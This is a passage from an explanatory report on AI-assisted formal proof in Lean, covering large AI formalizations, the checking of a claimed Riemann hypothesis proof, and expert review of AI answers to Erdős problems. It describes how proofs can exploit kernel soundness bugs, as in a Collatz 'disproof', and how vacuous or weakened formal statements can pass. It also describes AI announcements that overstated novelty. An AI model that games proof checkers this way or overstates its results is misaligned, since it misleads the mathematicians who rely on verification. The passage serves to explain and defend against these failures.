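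Lee and others on the sphere-packing project also found a more direct argument for one part of Viazovska's proof, because the original relied on technical results that would have taken a long time to formalize.

The Equational Theories Project produced new mathematics. Participants studied algebraic laws for a single operation, such as the commutative law, *x* ∘ *y* = *y* ∘ *x*, and asked which laws imply which others. The commutative law does not imply the associative law, for example, since taking the average of two numbers is commutative but not associative. The project covered 4,694 laws, which gave 22,028,942 possible implications. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) reports that the group settled all of them, with a proof in Lean for each answer. Programs found most of the proofs, and people worked on the hardest cases. Nobody could have refereed 22 million answers by hand. Because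 the kernel checked the proofs, Tao could accept contributions from strangers and from software.

Buzzard's project at Imperial College London turned up a more serious problem. In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found a wrong argument in a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby while formalizing some of the background. Crystalline cohomology, an important theory in algebraic geometry, relied on the result. Other experts then pointed to a correct proof elsewhere in the literature, so the theory was safe. The error had lasted almost sixty years in a paper that was cited but apparently seldom checked line by line.

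None of these projects found a fatal error in the theorem it set out to check. This is weak evidence about ordinary papers, because people chose theorems that came from eminent authors and had already been studied by many experts. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard was already 99.9% sure Wiles's proof was right.

Formalization has exposed worse problems in less famous work. While formalizing a 2013 paper by Vladimir Shchur on curved spaces, Sébastien Gouëzel found a gap in the proof of its main theorem. The two published a repair in 2019, along with a computer-checked version. In 2023 Tao found an easily fixed mistake in one of his own recent papers, where an expression divided by zero in one small case. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) describes a tool that helps authors look for such problems themselves, since even carefully proofread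 papers can have small gaps in their proofs or stated assumptions.

Formalization can also expose errors in AI-written mathematics. Buzzard had AI models write an exposition of a topic he needed for the Fermat project and read it himself. A company's formalization tool then produced an explicit counterexample to one of the exposition's claims, as he recounts in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. The models had described a standard construction incorrectly, and he had missed the error.

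### How AI reduced the cost

| What AI systems formalized | Date | Time | Lines of Lean | Reported or estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | 3 weeks | about 25,000 | Not stated |
| A graduate textbook | April 2026 | 1 week | 130,000 | No more than experts' salaries |
| Most of 26 textbooks | May 2026 | about 1 week each | 484,000 | 183 billion tokens |
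| Unit-distance counterexample | June 2026 | 3 weeks | 1.2 million | Not stated |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 11 days | 13 million | About $300,000 at list prices |
| A 145-page research paper | October 2026 | 36 hours | 270,000 | $200-a-month subscriptions |

In September 2025 the startup Math Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem, which also bounds the error in the predicted count of primes. Tao and Kontorovich had set this as a goal in January 2024, and volunteers had made partial progress in the 18 months before Gauss took over. Gauss needed three weeks, with guidance from experts. In February 2026 it also completed the formalization of the sphere-packing proof in 8 dimensions. That took Gauss a few days, but people had been preparing the project for almost two years, so those days were only part of the total work.

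Soon AI systems needed much less preparation. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had proposed a limit of *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, for some constant *C* (Morrison, *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*). By May 26 the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the new argument, but the formalization assumed one large theorem of number theory. The proof of that theorem takes more than 100 pages and uses global class field theory, which nobody had formalized. To Buzzard in 2025, formalizing that theory had "seemed like a fantasy".

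On June 26 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formal proof without that assumption. He had guided the company's model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks. Mathlib had 2.3 million lines at the time, after nine years of work.

The 2026 formal proof of the 246 bound on gaps between primes does not check Zhang's estimates, because Maynard's method does not require them.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

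The largest formalization so far is Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in August 2026. The agents followed a 1990s account of Wiles's argument, and the only mathematical guidance people gave them was occasional short remarks about priorities. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, says it lets people and AI agents prove linked statements in parallel. Its graph of statements plays much the same role as a blueprint.

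Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that before agents tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. The kernel would never have accepted a proof of a false lemma, but agents could have wasted days looking for one. On the last day of the run, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued about a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample.

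The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

The run used about six billion output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes. The Next Web estimated the cost at $300,000, or about two cents per line, using the list price of a similar model. Anthropic's actual cost was probably different because it ran its own model. Buzzard has a £1 million grant for five years, but his group is writing general mathematics for others to read and reuse, while the agents mostly proved only the special cases they needed.

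The finished code is also slow to compile and hard to maintain. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of code elsewhere in the project. Compiling everything takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 26% of the proof files changed, and most of those needed individual repairs.

### Formalizing ordinary papers

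By October, mathematicians were formalizing their own papers with consumer AI subscriptions. In two or three weeks, Armstrong and collaborators formalized two groups of well-known theorems about the Navier–Stokes equations and several recent papers. Each of the well-known results took about 48 hours. One AI agent manages the project and draws up a graph of the proof. It then freezes the important statements so that the agents writing the proofs can't change them. A cheap model does most of the writing and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger models fix the rest.

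*A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, now offers a basic set of prompts for autoformalizing any paper under 150 pages that relies only on its own results and Mathlib. In April, Armstrong had not expected to be able to do this by the end of the year.

Formalization can save experts a great deal of time when the argument is short. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written counterexample that answered a 60-year-old question by Alexander Grothendieck. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which an AI model produced within four hours. He then needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement was right and that the 1,076 lines compiled.

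### What is still hard to formalize

The best comparison between fields comes from Rammal and colleagues, whose agents formalized 2,855 of 4,007 statements (71%) from 26 textbooks. The agents formalized 99% of the statements in real analysis and 97% in complex analysis, but 60% in algebraic geometry, 56% in a course on manifolds and 40% in one on Lie groups, which describe continuous symmetries. They used about 3 million tokens per success in real analysis and more than 600 million per success in Lie groups.

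These percentages are somewhat generous, because a statement could count as a success even if it relied on another lemma that the book stated but whose formal proof was unfinished. AI judges also decided whether each formal statement matched the book, although their conclusions agreed with those of experts who inspected one of the books.

Most of the difference seems to come from what Mathlib already contains. It covers real analysis well, so the agents needed only 2,224 lines for that book, compared with 50,594 for Lie groups. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources and reached a similar conclusion. Success depended less on the field than on whether the models could build the missing definitions and lemmas. This also helps explain why Armstrong could formalize papers on partial differential equations, where Mathlib has large gaps. The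 agents built the background themselves, which took hundreds of thousands of lines.

In some fields, even the statement is hard to write. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), formally stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The post also mentions that the company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's statement means, and as of November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

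Ambiguity in the written proof is another obstacle. If a sentence can be read two ways, the author may be the only person who knows which was meant, so PaperFormalizer stops and prompts the author to clarify. This doesn't work for an old paper whose author has died.

Adding finished proofs to Mathlib is slow because experts review each addition. In September 2026, about 3,000 contributions were waiting, more than 600 of them in the active review queue. Reviewers were reluctant to read AI-written code because most of what they received was poor. Some AI enthusiasts want to formalize all of mathematics as quickly as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the goal but warn that doing it badly would probably cause "lasting damage".

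## What people must still check: the Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code, with no accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge drafted a prose version with Claude that ran past 250,000 pages, and that he chose not to publish it. Nobody could explain the whole argument, including Alpöge, who wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of it. The Lean and Mathlib communities nevertheless certified the proof as correct the next day.

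They could do this because a kernel can check every step without anyone understanding the argument. But a kernel confirms only that some formal statement follows from the axioms. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions on the Xena blog that people should ask before believing that AI-written Lean code proves a theorem:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
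2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities, follows the same four questions. Only the first requires someone to read mathematics. Programs do most of the checking for the other three, but people must choose the programs and run them correctly.

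### Is the formal statement right?

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + ⋯, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The hypothesis implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

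Mathlib's formal version is two lines long. It is the claim that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(*n* + 1) covers exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. The condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes that point from the hypothesis.

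Such details are easy to get wrong. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. It compiles but is false in Lean, because *a*, *b* and *c* can all be 0. This kind of mistake does limited harm, since the kernel will reject any proof of a false statement.

A true statement that is weaker than the intended claim is more dangerous. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* use the example that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A careless or dishonest translation might be "if *p* is prime and *p* = 4, then *p* is odd." No prime equals 4, so this statement is *vacuous* (true because it applies to nothing), and the kernel accepts a one-line proof of it.

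A finished proof is therefore good evidence against only one of these mistakes. Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is that Axiom's code proves it. If the statement had left a group off the list, it would be false and nobody could have proved it. But if one of its definitions were so loose that every simple group satisfied it, the statement would be easy to prove and mean little. Someone has to read the definitions to rule that out.

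The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because it is short and experts in Lean and number theory had already examined the definitions behind it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement more than ten months before Alpöge's release, so neither he nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. In the same project, Loeffler and Stoll proved Dirichlet's theorem, which implies, for example, that the sequence 3, 7, 11, 15, … contains infinitely many primes. A badly wrong definition of the zeta function would probably have caused problems in that proof.

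When authors supply their own definitions in Lean, a search for the placeholder `sorry` can miss a gap in the proof. In May 2025, González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a full Lean formalization, with no `sorry`, of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Five minutes later, a reader quoted a comment in the code that described its zeta function as a stub, meaning a stand-in for the real definition.

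People also have to compare the formal statement with the announcement. Alpöge's code proves five theorems, including the "generalized" Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that help count primes in sequences like the one above. Mathematicians often use the same name for a claim about much larger families of functions, and the code does not prove that claim. A researcher whose theorem depends on the generalized hypothesis has to check which version the theorem assumes.

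In other cases the difference is larger. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. About 290 theorems came with code, and Buzzard counts around 38 for which the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formalizations were complete. But a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

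Even if the code proves the right theorem, its proof may differ from the one in the paper. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that this happened with OpenAI's September proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under an outside force. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so although the theorem may still be correct, the Lean check is not evidence that the written argument is. This problem could not arise with the Riemann hypothesis because there was no written argument.

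Authors can also overstate their own results by accident. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, describes using Buzzard's questions to check the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages were stronger than what the files prove.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling a formal proof can be a serious obstacle. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He said he could not make any claims about the code until he had seen it compile, so the company gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, because AI-written code could in principle delete files.

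*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) is the best record of the Riemann proof's first day. Andrew Sutherland, who had searched for narrow tuples in Polymath8, ran the checks at MIT with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The archive contained 175,187 modules (separate files of Lean code).

| Time on November 20 (UTC) | Check | Result |
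|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| about 18:17 | Recheck every module with Lean's own kernel | All accepted |
| 19:05 | Check the exported proof with nanoda, a separate kernel | Accepted after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| 21:19 | Check the exported proof with con-leche, another kernel | Accepted after 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| 21:19 | Compare the five theorems with an independent statement of them | All five match |
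| about 21:55 | Check every module with lean4lean, a third separate kernel | All accepted, five of them only after Sutherland raised a time limit |

Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build with the official ones and found them identical, byte for byte. This rules out tampering with the library on which the statement depends.

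By the time of the certificate, at 13:55 the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The export is a plain list of definitions and proof terms, about 62 gigabytes unpacked. It contains no instructions for a computer to run, so checking it is safe even if the original code was malicious.

### Does it prove that statement?

A theorem named `riemannHypothesis` can compile without proving the Riemann hypothesis. The code might define its own zeta function under a familiar name, or change the meaning of a symbol. Someone reading through 17 million lines would probably miss either one.

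Comparator, a program from the Lean developers, separates the statement from the proof. Someone writes a short *challenge file* that imports only Mathlib and states the theorems, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly those statements, using the same definitions and only permitted axioms, and runs the submitted proof through one or more kernels. A person has to read only the challenge file and the definitions it uses.

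For the Riemann hypothesis, the community wrote a challenge file with all five theorems. Its export is 351 megabytes, less than 1% of the size of the proof's export. Comparator's comparison step and a separate program included with con-leche both confirmed that the statements match those in the proof.

These tools are recent. In November 2025, when someone asked on Lean's online forum how to check that an AI's solution proved the right statement, Buzzard and Morrison (2025) pointed to Comparator and an older tool called SafeVerify. A month later, Rute (2025) described Comparator as "at best, in beta". Rute also warned that every added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust", but said one might be acceptable if it stands for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize.

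### Could the kernel be wrong?

Until 2026 people had found very few bugs that could make a Lean checker accept a false proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this changed when AI models became very good at finding bugs. A short spike of discoveries followed in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants. Meanwhile, AI systems were writing longer proofs, and some people began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

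The most visible case involved the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted without any `sorry`. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later.

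The usual defense against such bugs is to run the proof through a second kernel written by someone else. According to slides by Lean (2026), disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. But the false Collatz proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside kernel. That version had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had already fixed. The proof used both bugs, so one kernel failed to inspect the part that the other wrongly accepted.

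This test is harder than the one human reviewers usually face. Two kernels with rare, unrelated bugs are very unlikely to fail on the same proof by accident, but someone who knows both bugs can construct a proof that gets past both. The risk may therefore be higher than the chance of an accidental failure. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

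Lean4lean is a separate program from the official kernel, but it would not have helped in this episode because its developer had copied the part of the design that contained the bug. Adding another checker of the same design helps much less than adding one with a different design, just as adding another human reader helps less when the readers share an assumption.

The developers responded partly by encouraging a wider variety of checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests checkers from different developers, had 36 by early December. But Breitner thought the real solution was a checker proven never to accept a false theorem.

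Breitner began in July, while on leave before the birth of a child. The first attempt was a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. When it simplified an expression, for example, it had to prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proofs made it too slow to use.

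Con-leche does not have to justify every step as it runs, because the proof is about the checker itself. This makes it fast, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted consistently in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. This also answers the worry that Lean's logic, and not just a program that implements it, might be flawed.

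The proof about con-leche covers its source code, but the compiler that turns the code into a working program could still have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug that affected one would be unlikely to affect the other. Another possible weakness is circularity, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. This would let a false Riemann proof through only if the kernel had accepted a wrong proof about con-leche and con-leche also had a bug that the Riemann proof happened to exploit.

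On November 20, the versions of con-leche and con-ron included with Lean could not check the Riemann proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted the whole proof that evening, and con-ron had accepted it by November 22.

The certificate lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that the kernel was still running over the full export on the morning of November 22. The certificate therefore seems to have slightly overstated what the logs recorded, though the difference is small because the kernel had already accepted each of the 175,187 modules separately. Buzzard had said he was waiting for the complete Comparator run.

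A much shorter version soon made that easier. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running Comparator on this version with six kernels. The run took five hours, and all six kernels accepted the proof.

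Claude helped write the original proof, the shorter proof and con-leche, and Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks. This would be a serious weakness if everything depended on Claude's judgment, but people wrote the official kernel and nanoda, and Sutherland published the exported proof and the commands so that others could repeat the checks. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads can run con-leche on the full proof in less than four minutes.

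Some people still expect a flawed AI-written proof to pass these checks. The post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result, that it will pass Comparator, and that experienced Lean users will need at least 48 hours to find out that it is flawed. The flaw could be in the kernel or in the statement. For the Riemann proof, a flaw in the statement seems very unlikely because the statement is short and familiar. The risk is greater for theorems that need thousands of lines of new definitions.

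### A false alarm in public

On the day of the release, a self-described graduate student in physics announced a potentially fatal flaw in the proof. On November 23, two days after the certificate, the student wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann" and linked to a preprint. Singal (2026) traces how these claims spread in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*. Four accounts that shared one of the posts had about 870,000 followers in total, without adjusting for overlap. Gary Marcus, a well-known academic critic of AI, also helped spread the claims. The prediction market Polymarket mentioned them, and Singal thinks this may have moved the odds a little.

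The claim was a false alarm, and experts had enough information to recognize it as one. If the code did not prove the hypothesis, either Mathlib's statement of it was wrong, the comparison programs had missed a difference, or every kernel had accepted a false step. People had checked each of these possibilities before the preprint appeared. In 2010, by contrast, reviewers sometimes discussed an objection to Deolalikar's argument for days before deciding whether it was serious.

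Most people who saw the posts could not run a kernel or judge a definition in Mathlib, so they had to decide whom to believe. Singal argues that many AI skeptics wanted the proof to fail. Formal checking helps experts settle an objection much faster, but it does little to stop a wrong objection from spreading among people who don't know that experts have settled it.

### Is a certificate enough?

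By late November, experts had little doubt that the theorem was true. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero". The experts disagreed more about how much the proof had achieved, given that nobody understood it.

One view is that the certificate settles what matters. In *We have proof automation now*, Adam Langley (2026), a programmer writing about software, says of a proof that once the statement is correct, "only its existence matters". Langley adds some practical exceptions, such as proofs so complicated that they overload the checker. Someone who uses a verified program mainly needs to know that it meets its specification, and does not have to study the proof.

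Many uses of the Riemann hypothesis don't require understanding its proof. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved now hold without that assumption. Volunteers have already used the proof, without having to understand it, to establish Robin's inequality, which is that the sum of the divisors of *n* is less than *e*^γ *n* log log *n* for every whole number *n* above 5,040, where *e*^γ is about 1.78. Mathematicians knew that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and someone had already formalized the connection. The volunteers combined that code with the code for the proof of the hypothesis to get a formal proof of the inequality, which passed a full Comparator run.

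Terence Tao has argued that finding and verifying a proof is only the first stage of solving a problem. In a July talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians, described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, he said that people then have to explain the proof well enough for others to understand it, and the community has to accept it as worth using. The most successful results end up in textbooks. Tao said AI systems are already good at the first stage, but "it is not enough to generate and verify the proofs".

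Tao's reason is partly practical. Engineers and physicists take their mathematics from textbooks, not from the latest research papers, so a result that nobody can explain may never reach them. AI models also depend on the clear definitions and mature theories that mathematicians have developed over centuries.

In September, before the proofs that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, Tao (2026) also warned that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances if people learned little from it. He pointed out that the answer would make little direct difference to weather forecasting or other uses of the equations. The problem was valuable mainly because working on it could lead to new methods.

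Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, argues that counting proofs used to be a reasonable way to reward understanding, because a new proof nearly always meant that somebody understood something new. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), he proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit mathematicians have received for proving open problems.

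These views conflict less than they seem to, because whether a certificate is enough depends on its purpose. Using Robin's inequality only requires knowing that it is true. Extending the method to the larger families of functions that Alpöge's code leaves out requires understanding how it works, though it is less clear that a person has to be the one who understands it. Claude helped shorten the proof by a factor of more than 200 in five days, so AI systems may be able to do much of the explaining and extending too. If so, Tao's argument that people should understand mathematics would still stand, but the practical argument for it would be weaker.

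### How far people have got

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three AI-assisted results released on November 20, from most to least "digested". The first, about the Euler equations of fluid flow, has a readable paper as well as Lean code. The second, about Navier–Stokes, has a paper that makes the general strategy clear but still needs professional writing. The Riemann proof comes last because it existed only in Lean.

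The broad idea comes from Sergei Stepanov's method for a similar problem about curves over finite number systems. To limit how many points such a curve can have, Stepanov constructed a function that is zero many times over at each point. In the simplest case, that function is a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times over at each point, there can be at most ten points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of being zero many times over. According to Alpöge, Claude's idea was to imitate repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

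Knowing this is far from being able to follow the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of three AI systems, and by November 22 it had reached 265 pages. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements. The guide does not prove any of the thirteen outright, so it is not a complete written proof, although the Lean code shows that the theorem is true.

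On November 25, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), the proof still lacked a full exposition and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving the problem. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, speak about the proof.

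Experts made faster progress with an earlier, related AI proof. On October 6, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under this weaker hypothesis, zeros can have real parts other than 1/2, but all real parts must be below some fixed number less than 1. Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the proof by October 19, unlike other recent AI proofs.

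Those experts had a considerable advantage because the proof relied partly on techniques that two of them, Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, had pioneered. Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", so specialists could recognize the pieces and concentrate on how they fit together. Alpöge's proof, however, draws on so many parts of number theory that few people, if any, know all of them well. Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. Until they do, mathematicians will probably have to divide the work of understanding it, as Polymath8 did with Zhang's proof, even though they no longer need to find out whether it is correct.

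## How experts have reviewed AI-written proofs

In October 2025, a year before the Riemann proof, OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, announced on social media that the company's GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website listed these problems as open, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports. GPT-5 had found published papers, unknown to Bloom, that already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

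The arguments were right, since they were already in the literature. The mistake was about novelty, which a proof assistant would not have caught because it accepts any valid proof, published or not. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, accused the model of passing off other people's answers as its own. But Mark Sellke, one of the mathematicians involved, had described the problems more carefully as "listed as open". Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney later gave their account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), which lists the ten problems and ten others on which GPT-5 had found published partial progress. The search was useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that were already solved.

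### The Erdős problems site

Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters before his death in 1996. Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023 and added a comment section for each problem in August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The site's label "open" roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician has searched online for a published solution and failed to find one, according to *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

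The comment sections became a place for small-scale distributed expert review. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted an argument about Problem 1102 that he had found without AI. Terence Tao replied the same day that it had a flaw, but after a quick exchange he agreed that the argument worked after all.

Users can be just as quick to find that a result is old. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a solution to Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. They believed it was the first time a language model had solved an open Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. It was the second time Barreto had made this mistake, and he asked everyone on the site to search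 the literature more thoroughly. A team at Google had already found the 1977 solution, but Barreto and Price could not have known this because the team had not yet published its findings.

By January 4, 2026, the two had a solution to Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how people checked it. Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the company Harmonic, to get a proof in Lean. The problem's wording on the site was vague, so users also had to work out which version Erdős had meant. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one and found none. Anyone who judges an AI solution on the site has to ask whether the proof is valid, whether it answers the intended problem, and whether it is new. Novelty is a matter of degree, and Barreto has since stressed that the argument closely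 follows earlier human work.

This kind of review depends on people being willing to read. Bloom complains about AI-generated papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human has read" and nobody is going to read. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, and relies on Barreto to help find experts who will. Some experts have also lost interest. Tao has stepped back from the site to get other work done, and Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, no longer tries to solve them.

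### Google's count of wrong answers

Feng and colleagues published their AI's failures as well as its correct answers, while most announcements mention only the correct answers. In December 2025 they gave Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model, all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. They used Aletheia's built-in AI reviewer to decide which answers people should read.

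| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that the AI reviewer passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new answers | 4 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally wrong. Only 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the intended problem, and 2% of the 200 were also new. The 13 successes don't give a success rate for all 700 problems, because people did not grade the answers that the AI reviewer had rejected, and some of those may have been right.

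Fifty answers were technically correct but of little use, because Aletheia had interpreted the problem in a way that Erdős did not intend, often making it trivial. A careless translation into Lean can produce similarly vacuous theorems, but here the misunderstanding was in ordinary prose. The cause was usually a technical term with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's site explains which meaning it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia this information. Other problems contained copying errors, and Problem 75 was copied accurately but Erdős himself had stated it wrongly.

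Most of the team were not specialists in the relevant areas, so they first discarded wrong answers quickly, accepting some errors of judgment. This left 27 candidates for experts to examine carefully. The longest and hardest part was finding out whether the answers addressed the right problem and whether someone had already published them. At one point, nine answers appeared to be new. That number fell as the team searched further, again when they showed the results privately to outside experts, and again after publication. These reductions all came from older papers, not from errors in the proofs. The first version of the paper reported five new solutions and eight old ones, and the corrected version reports four and nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives the original numbers.

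One of the older solutions was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realized that it answered a question by Erdős. Feng and colleagues warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. They consider none of the four new results substantial enough for its own research paper.

Experts also disagreed about correctness. Of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's first answer to Problem 1051, four accepted it and one rejected it because the model justified one step only by "standard comparison theorems". They argued but never agreed, so the team used an answer from another run. A referee can ask a human author for the missing details and judge from the reply whether the author knew them.

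### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran an experiment called *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They posed ten questions from their own unpublished research so that nobody could look up the answers. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger papers, and each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The team posted the answers in encrypted form so they could later show that they had known them from the start, then released them on February 13, about a week after the questions.

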